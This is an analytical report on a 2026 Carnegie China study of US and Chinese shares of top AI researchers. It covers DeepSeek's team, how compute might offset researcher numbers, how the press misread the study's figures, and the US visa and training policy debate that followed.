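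*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from NeurIPS and four other conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably, though the number of such papers may still have risen because the conferences grew so fast. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to products, and that what they still release may be essentially academic research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding also fell slightly, from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022.

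A count of conference authors will make China look stronger than it is if American companies keep more of their work secret than Chinese institutions do. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) gave reasons to suspect that they do. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, and China's habit of releasing models openly may encourage researchers there to publish. Leading American researchers, meanwhile, increasingly work in "secretive frontier labs".

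A fairly small number of unpublished researchers in the United States could cancel China's lead. If the Carnegie shares apply to all authors, about 1,600 more NeurIPS authors worked in China than in the United States. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies in August 2026. The two countries would be level if about one in thirteen of those people worked in the United States and would have published at NeurIPS under more open rules. But many of the 20,900 are engineers who would never write a conference paper, and some already publish or work outside the United States. Chinese companies have unpublished researchers too. Secrecy could therefore matter as much as the published gap, but these figures are not enough to determine which country has more researchers once secrecy is taken into account.

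### Who builds the leading models?

Model developers sometimes credit everyone who worked on a release, so outsiders can study some of the teams directly. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston studied DeepSeek's team this way. The first edition of their study, in April 2025, covered the 223 researchers behind the company's first five main papers. The Hoover Institution and Stanford HAI published an update in June 2026 that added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models and raised the total to 356 people. Johnston and Zegart call the 31 who worked on all seven papers the Key Team.

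Of the 356 DeepSeek researchers, 271 have known affiliations, and 145 of those (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share for all 356 could be between 41% and 65%, depending on the histories of the other 85. Only ten of the 31 Key Team members had exclusively Chinese careers. Unless many of the other 21 have unknown histories, foreign experience is more common among Key Team members than among the rest.

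This does not necessarily contradict accounts of DeepSeek as entirely home-grown. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* described the team behind R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025, as "entirely educated in China". The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside the country. But a foreign affiliation can come from a job or a research visit as well as a degree, so a researcher educated wholly in China can still have worked abroad. R1's core contributors are also only some of the people behind the seven papers.

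The 80 DeepSeek researchers who had ever had an American affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. The median for the whole pool was 681, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a few very highly cited people can raise an average a lot. The median had been 249 a year earlier, and Johnston and Zegart attribute part of the rise to the attention DeepSeek's 2025 papers received.

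Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile contributors ended up in China, and they conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave. Their sample is poorly suited to that question because it consists of people who wrote papers for a company in Hangzhou. Most of them would be in China whatever other Chinese researchers did. The Economist found that only 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019.

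Chinese-trained researchers also help build American models. The Economist looked up 483 GPT-5 contributors and found that 15%, or about 72, had a Chinese degree. That is well below the roughly 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions who took their first degree in China, but the 483 include marketing, design and leadership staff. If all 72 were researchers, and researchers made up 43% of the list, the Chinese-educated share of researchers would also be about 35%.

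A leaked list described half of Meta's superintelligence team as being from China, which suggests a much higher share than at OpenAI. But "from China" could refer to birth, citizenship or education, so the two companies' figures can't be compared directly.

These teams are small compared with the national totals. DeepSeek's 356 authors equal about 3% of the estimated 10,400 NeurIPS authors in China, so both countries have far more researchers than a leading lab needs. A larger pool still gives labs more people to choose from, and The Economist argued that it raises the chance of breakthroughs and helps new methods spread faster. But another thousand researchers may add little to the best model. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* reported from the first DeepSeek study that the company's core team was uniformly strong, whereas a few very highly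 cited individuals stood out at OpenAI, a difference that a national headcount doesn't show.

A count of researchers by country also doesn't show moves between companies in the same country. Nolan reported that in June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Moves like these can affect which company has the best model without changing the number of researchers in America.

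### Researchers and computing power

The Economist pointed out that American researchers have better access to advanced chips and plenty of capital behind them. The investment firm Aberdeen, in *Who's winning the AI race?* (2026), also put the United States ahead in private investment, and listed energy infrastructure, open-source development and the use of AI in manufacturing among China's strengths.

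A simple formula from economics gives a sense of how computing power could offset a lead in researchers. Suppose that a country's research output is

output = researchers^w × computing power^(1 − w)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of researchers. If w is 0.8, then 10% more researchers raise output by about 8%, while 10% more computing power raises it by about 2%. The table gives the weight that researchers would need for China to draw level.

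| American advantage in computing power | With 1.19 researchers in China for each one in the US | With 2 researchers in China for each one in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 times | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The 1.19 is Carnegie China's ratio for 2025, and the computing advantages are only illustrations. With today's small lead in researchers, China would be ahead in AI only if researchers mattered far more than computing power. The formula also assumes that all researchers are equally good and share the country's chips, but many NeurIPS authors are students who will never get to use a large company's computers.

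DeepSeek is the best-known evidence on the other side, because it came close to the American leaders although US export controls limited its access to chips. Zegart and Johnston used the company to argue for the importance of people in the first edition of their study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). According to the Hoover Institution's summary, they think controls on AI hardware may slow China's progress but won't stop it. A strong team can evidently make up for some missing hardware, but it is less clear whether it can make up for all of it, since China's best models remain behind.

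The gap between the best American and Chinese AI models has become much smaller. Stanford's AI Index uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In May 2023 the top American model led the top Chinese one by more than 300 points, according to Fortune (2026). By March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led China's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points.

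Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero, so Fortune's figure of 2.7% for that lead means little. Under the standard formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. A 300-point lead would raise that to about 85%. Arena mostly measures which answers people like, so a model can score nearly as high as another there and still do worse on long or difficult tasks.

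The number of researchers in a country changes slowly, so it probably has little to do with short-term changes in the gap between American and Chinese AI. In June 2026, after a new Chinese release, The Economist's *China is having another AI moment* (2026) said that America's lead might be the smallest in over a year, which suggests that the gap had widened again after DeepSeek narrowed it in January 2025. The timing of releases, access to chips and the discoveries of individual teams are more likely causes of such swings.

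### Could researchers lead results by several years?

The number of researchers today may matter more for the models built over the next decade than for current ones. In the article summarised by ifeng, Ma described AI as a marathon and argued that China's advantage is hard to copy because building up talent takes decades. Nearly half of AI researchers in China are students, and one who helped with a paper in 2025 might be running a research team in the early 2030s.

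The record so far is compatible with a delay of several years between a lead in authors and a lead in models. American institutions had nearly 60% of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 46% in 2022, and American companies have led in models ever since. The number of authors in China grew quickly over the same period, and Chinese models later closed most of the gap. But Chinese labs also had more money by then, and could learn from American papers and models. A comparison of two countries over a few years can't separate these causes.

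If researchers matter most and their effect takes three to seven years to appear, China's lead in authors should produce a lead in models between about 2028 and 2032. The Economist calculated that China could have twice as many top researchers as America by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. In the Carnegie and MacroPolo data, the number of authors in China for each one in the United States rose from 0.18 in 2019 to 0.58 in 2022 and 1.19 in 2025. Growth in this ratio slowed from about threefold to twofold, and the ratio would have to grow another 1.7 times to reach two by 2028. If China had that many researchers and similar access to chips but its models still trailed in the early 2030s, the idea that competition over models is mainly competition for talent would look doubtful.

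Some Chinese commentators also warn against reading too much into such counts. In July 2026, two months before the Carnegie study came out, the economist Xi Chunying wrote on Huxiu about two charts circulating online. One counted NeurIPS first authors by workplace and put China ahead in 2025. The other showed MacroPolo's finding that 47% of top AI researchers had taken their first degree in China. Many people had concluded from the charts that China had overtaken the United States in AI as a whole.

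Xi accepted that the trend was real but rejected the conclusion that it meant a lead in AI. The first chart covered only the lead author of each paper at one conference, and the second showed where people had studied, not where they worked. Xi credited China with a huge engineering workforce, complete supply chains, a large market and the ability to turn research into products quickly, and the United States with an advantage in original research, advanced chips, computing power, capital and attracting people from abroad. Because papers are only the start of innovation, Xi thought success would depend on how well a country combines all of these.

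Xi offered no way to weigh these strengths against each other, so the article is more useful as a warning about the charts than as a guide to who is ahead. One of the objections doesn't apply to Carnegie China's data, which cover where researchers work as well as where they studied. Ma and Yang agree with Xi's larger point that each country has different advantages across Huang's five layers, and they limit their claim about talent to one layer, models.

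## How was the study used in the US–China debate?

News organisations first used the study to show that China had overtaken the United States. From October, some used it to show that China struggles to recruit foreigners. Damien Ma used it to argue that Washington should withdraw Proclamation 10043, the 2020 order that bars some Chinese graduate students from entering the United States. As of early December 2026, no American policy response to the study is apparent.

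### The week of the Washington summit

Ma and Yang published their results on 23 September 2026, the same week Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington. The News International covered the study on 25 September, the same day it published its takeaways from the summit.

Trump had visited Beijing in May. Those talks were mainly about trade, and chip export controls were a minor topic, according to Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI* (2026). Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* reports that the two governments were also setting up joint boards for economic and AI oversight.

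AI was already causing friction between the US and China. The White House had accused China of stealing AI technology, members of both parties in Congress worried about possible sales of Nvidia chips to China, and Beijing had reportedly moved to block Meta's purchase of Manus. Yingyi Ma, a sociologist at Syracuse University, told TIME that an "A.I. cold war" was beginning.

Journalists were also writing about competition for talent before the study came out. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) described the two governments as increasingly fighting over researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. On 7 September, Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reported that thousands of Chinese researchers were leaving America. It cited uncertain funding and heightened scrutiny in the United States, and larger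 research budgets in China. Readers of that article could easily have taken Ma and Yang's result as more evidence of an exodus, although Ma and Yang didn't count departures.

### Opposite headlines from the same data

On the day of publication, The Information reported that China led the United States in top AI talent. Three days later, the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español published *Carrera por la IA* (2026), whose full headline refers to China's "uncomfortable" advantage. On 28 September, Stan also opened with China overtaking the United States, but the headline on the page was more exact: more elite AI researchers now work in China.

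Press coverage changed emphasis after the New York Times wrote about China's recruitment problems on 6 October. The Straits Times and IANS then ran headlines about China struggling to attract foreigners.

The data support both kinds of headline. China had more researchers in the sample (4,174 to 3,514), and the United States had far more researchers from abroad (2,300 to 118). Most errors came from treating where researchers work as evidence of where they had moved or what they preferred.

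| Outlet | What it reported | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | China is the "top destination" for elite AI talent | 97% of the researchers in China took their first degree there |
| Herald Economy | China overtook the United States in absorbing global talent | The United States has about 19 times as many researchers from abroad |
| RT en Español | Elite researchers "prefer" to work in China | The study has no data on preferences, and some researchers may have wanted to go to America but failed to get a visa |
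| Segye Ilbo | More top researchers "chose" China than the United States | The same problem applies |
| The News International | The number of Chinese-trained researchers in the United States rose by 4 percentage points last year | Their share of the American workforce rose by 4 points over three years |
| IANS | One researcher moved from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America | The ratio doesn't count moves |
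| IANS | "Foreign-born" scientists remain critical to American AI | The study records where people took their first degree, not where they were born |

The wording of the Carnegie Endowment study made some of these errors more likely. Its subtitle says that the United States and China are extending their lead in "producing and attracting" top talent, but China attracts very few researchers from other countries. The study also presents the 30-to-1 ratio as a balance of "talent flows". The comparison with 2022 beneath it correctly describes the ratio as the number of Chinese-origin researchers in America for each American-origin researcher in China, but a reporter in a hurry could miss that.

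Some reports were more careful. Stan correctly described the 4-point rise as a change in share and explained that researchers had entered their own career histories. The News International reported that the sample covered roughly 40% of the conference's authors. RT en Español gave the workplace and origin figures accurately but did not mention that the United States still gains researchers from abroad and leads in net flow.

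In October the scientific journal Nature also cited the study, according to ifeng, which took from Nature's report the rise in China's retention rate.

### Ma's case for withdrawing the proclamation

Ma and Yang made no policy recommendations in their key takeaways. On 15 October, Ma spoke to the National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR), a New York non-profit organisation. On its page for the interview, *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the committee gives the workplace figures correctly and notes that many researchers from China don't stay there. It then asks what the United States could do to attract and keep top researchers.

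In November Ma called for withdrawing the 2020 proclamation in the Washington Post. According to ifeng's Chinese summary, he argued that America's rapid progress in AI depends heavily on talented people from China. The summary adds material from The Economist, Nature and others, so it isn't always clear which evidence Ma used.

Ma opened with Kaiming He, and the summary also mentions Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs the chipmaker AMD recently bought for $8.2 billion. Both show how much researchers from China have contributed to American AI, but neither came to America as a graduate student from a Chinese university, the route the proclamation restricts.

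The summary also mentions an OpenAI livestream in April, when social media users noticed that at least half of the young Asian researchers around its chief executive, Sam Altman, were of Chinese descent. That is weak evidence about the company's workforce. The study is much better evidence for Ma's premise, because about 36% of the sampled researchers working in America earned their first degree in China.

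If visa rules are keeping people away, changing them could help with the drop in new arrivals that Sheehan and Zhuang suspected in their 2025 Carnegie Endowment article.

The study can't show how many researchers the United States would gain if Trump withdrew the proclamation. The United States and China would have had equal numbers of NeurIPS authors in 2025 if about 800 of those in China had worked in America instead. For the proclamation alone to account for those 800, roughly one in 31 to one in 19 of the students Georgetown estimates it kept out between 2020 and 2024 would need to have published at the conference that year while working in China. That seems high for students from so many fields.

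Withdrawing the order now would also take time to have an effect. Students who applied after the change might start in autumn 2027 and publish their first NeurIPS papers a year or two later.

Others reach similar conclusions about openness without relying on Ma's figures. Brookings argues that the United States should now worry about falling behind China and can no longer assume it will attract the world's best technologists. The evidence from NeurIPS fits the claim about attracting talent better than the claim about falling behind, since America's share of researchers has fallen but its companies still have the strongest models.

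### The security case for tighter limits

When Trump signed the proclamation in 2020, his stated reason was that Beijing uses some Chinese graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to collect American intellectual property. Several Republicans have since called for going further:

- In March 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked six universities for information about their Chinese students and called the student visa system a "Trojan horse" for Beijing.
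- The same month, Representative Riley Moore introduced a bill to end student visas for all Chinese citizens. He cited five Chinese students whom the FBI had accused of photographing a military exercise in Michigan and misleading investigators.
- In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced plans to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields or with links to the Communist Party.

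The security argument also applies to company staff. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked as a software engineer at Google, with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. A jury convicted him in January 2026. An employee with access to such systems could give a competitor information that would otherwise take years and a lot of money to develop.

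All these politicians took their positions before the study came out, so none of them relied on it. Some of its findings could still support their case. If more than a third of top researchers in America trained in China, Beijing could try to pressure many people through their relatives or future careers. Some of the roughly 600 returnees in the sample will also have brought back skills they learned in America.

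The study can't show how many people took secrets or worked for the Chinese military, and it doesn't record citizenship. NeurIPS papers are public, so keeping their authors out of the United States would do little to keep that research from China. The greater risk is in unpublished work at companies, which a conference count covers poorly.

The study gives a better idea of what very broad restrictions could cost. The table repeats MacroPolo's 2020 expulsion exercise with the 2025 sample:

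| | Researchers in China | Researchers in the United States | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual count | 4,174 | 3,514 | 1.2 to 1 |
| If all Chinese-trained researchers left America for China | about 5,420 | about 2,260 | 2.4 to 1 |

None of the proposals above goes that far, and in practice some of the researchers would go to Britain, Singapore or elsewhere. But the United States would now lose about 36% of its top researchers, compared with 29% in MacroPolo's 2020 estimate.

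Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a related objection to Rubio's plan. In a WIRED article summarised in CSET's *Trump's Crackdown on Foreign Student Visas Could Derail Critical AI Research*, she said that anyone hoping to help China win at AI would start by disrupting the flow of talented people into America. The large share of foreigners among researchers in America supports her concern, but it doesn't show how many people would stay away after a given number of visa revocations.

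Trump himself hasn't consistently favoured tighter limits. In August 2025, three months after Rubio's announcement, he said that America would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

ChinaFile's *The Right Way to Bring Chinese STEM Talent Back to the U.S.* (2021) accepted that illicit technology transfer was a legitimate concern but argued that many of Trump's restrictions were far broader than necessary. Ma and Yang's published figures can't show how broad the restrictions should be, because they don't separate graduates of universities with military ties from other Chinese graduates.

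### Training more Americans

Vice President JD Vance would put domestic training first. In a May 2025 interview with Newsmax, he rejected the idea that America needs to import foreign students and professors to do great things, and said the country should invest in its own people. He cited the space programme of the 1950s and 1960s, which he said was built mostly by American citizens, with help from some German and Jewish scientists.

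Another argument for this approach, which Vance didn't make, is that Beijing can stop its own citizens from travelling, as its new rules show, but not American graduates.

The study provides some support for this view. About half of the fall in the share of top AI researchers who work in the United States comes from the fall in the share who trained there, and nearly nine in ten of those who trained there have stayed in the country.

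The United States would have needed about 740 more American-trained researchers, a 54% increase, to match China in the 2025 sample through domestic training alone. This assumes that 89% of them would have stayed and that nothing else would have changed. A student who starts university in 2027 is unlikely to publish at NeurIPS until the early 2030s, and China's total would probably keep growing in the meantime.

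More American students would also add little if they only took doctoral places that would otherwise have gone to foreign students. The United States would also need more places, supervisors and research money. The study has no data on applications or admissions, so it can't show whether too few Americans want to do this work or too few can get a place.

According to Hsiao, the Hoover Institution and Stanford researchers who studied DeepSeek argue instead that, as China trains more researchers, visa restrictions and export controls alone can no longer close America's talent gap. That is a reason to strengthen American training, but not to recruit fewer foreigners. A country can train its own researchers and also recruit foreign ones, who can then teach its students.

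### Objections to the idea of a race

Some analysts think the question in the study's title, who is ahead in the talent race, is the wrong one. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, describes a competition between two systems rather than a zero-sum race for individual scientists. He wrote the brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less military foreign policy. He thinks America's main advantage has been its openness to people from around the world, whom it attracts, keeps and puts to work in a strong research system. He warns that limiting Chinese access could harm the United States more than China.

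Joy Dantong Ma, who wrote MacroPolo's 2019 analysis, made a similar point at the time. She told MIT Technology Review that the "AI race mentality" led people to see talent as a zero-sum game. She thought freer movement would strengthen research in both countries and make it easier to agree on global standards for AI ethics.

The study reports its results as shares, which makes the contest look more zero-sum than it is. One country's share can rise only if another's falls, but the number of NeurIPS authors grew in both the US and China. This growth doesn't settle the security question, though, because military advantage depends on the two countries' relative strength.

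The study also can't measure cooperation, because it assigns each researcher to one country. If a Tsinghua student and a Stanford professor write a paper together, the study counts one researcher for each country, just as it would if they had written separate papers.

Other evidence suggests that cooperation is declining. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) cites Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who says the share of papers co-written by Chinese and American researchers has fallen in recent years. Authors in China led 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science research, put out in 2025. That was double the 2020 level.

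A scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee wrote on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." If many Chinese researchers left NeurIPS for other conferences, a future edition of the study could show China declining even as its research grew.

### Reactions in China and Washington

On 19 November ifeng used Ma's argument for American openness mainly as evidence of Chinese strength. It mentioned his proposal to withdraw the proclamation only near the end, then concluded that even the most critical observers had to acknowledge China's ability to train talented people. In one headline, it reported that nearly 60% of top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that 41% stayed there to work. A reader could take this to mean that China keeps 41% of its own graduates, but the actual figure is 69%.

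ifeng is a commercial news site. It is unclear how much China's state media used the study.

No US lawmaker, official or AI company is known to have responded publicly to the study. The articles by The News International, RT en Español, IANS and ifeng don't mention any response. This is weak evidence, because a member of Congress could cite the figures in a hearing or letter without press coverage.

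American policy has moved further from what Ma recommends. The administration had proposed the $103,265 H-1B fee before Stan wrote about the study, and in October it proposed new charges for foreign graduates who want to work in the United States. Both proposals cover every nationality, and there is no sign that either was a response to Ma and Yang's findings.

AI companies already treat leading researchers as scarce, whatever they think of the study. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, reported pay packages of more than $100 million for top researchers. It also quoted Altman calling DeepSeek's team "very talented".
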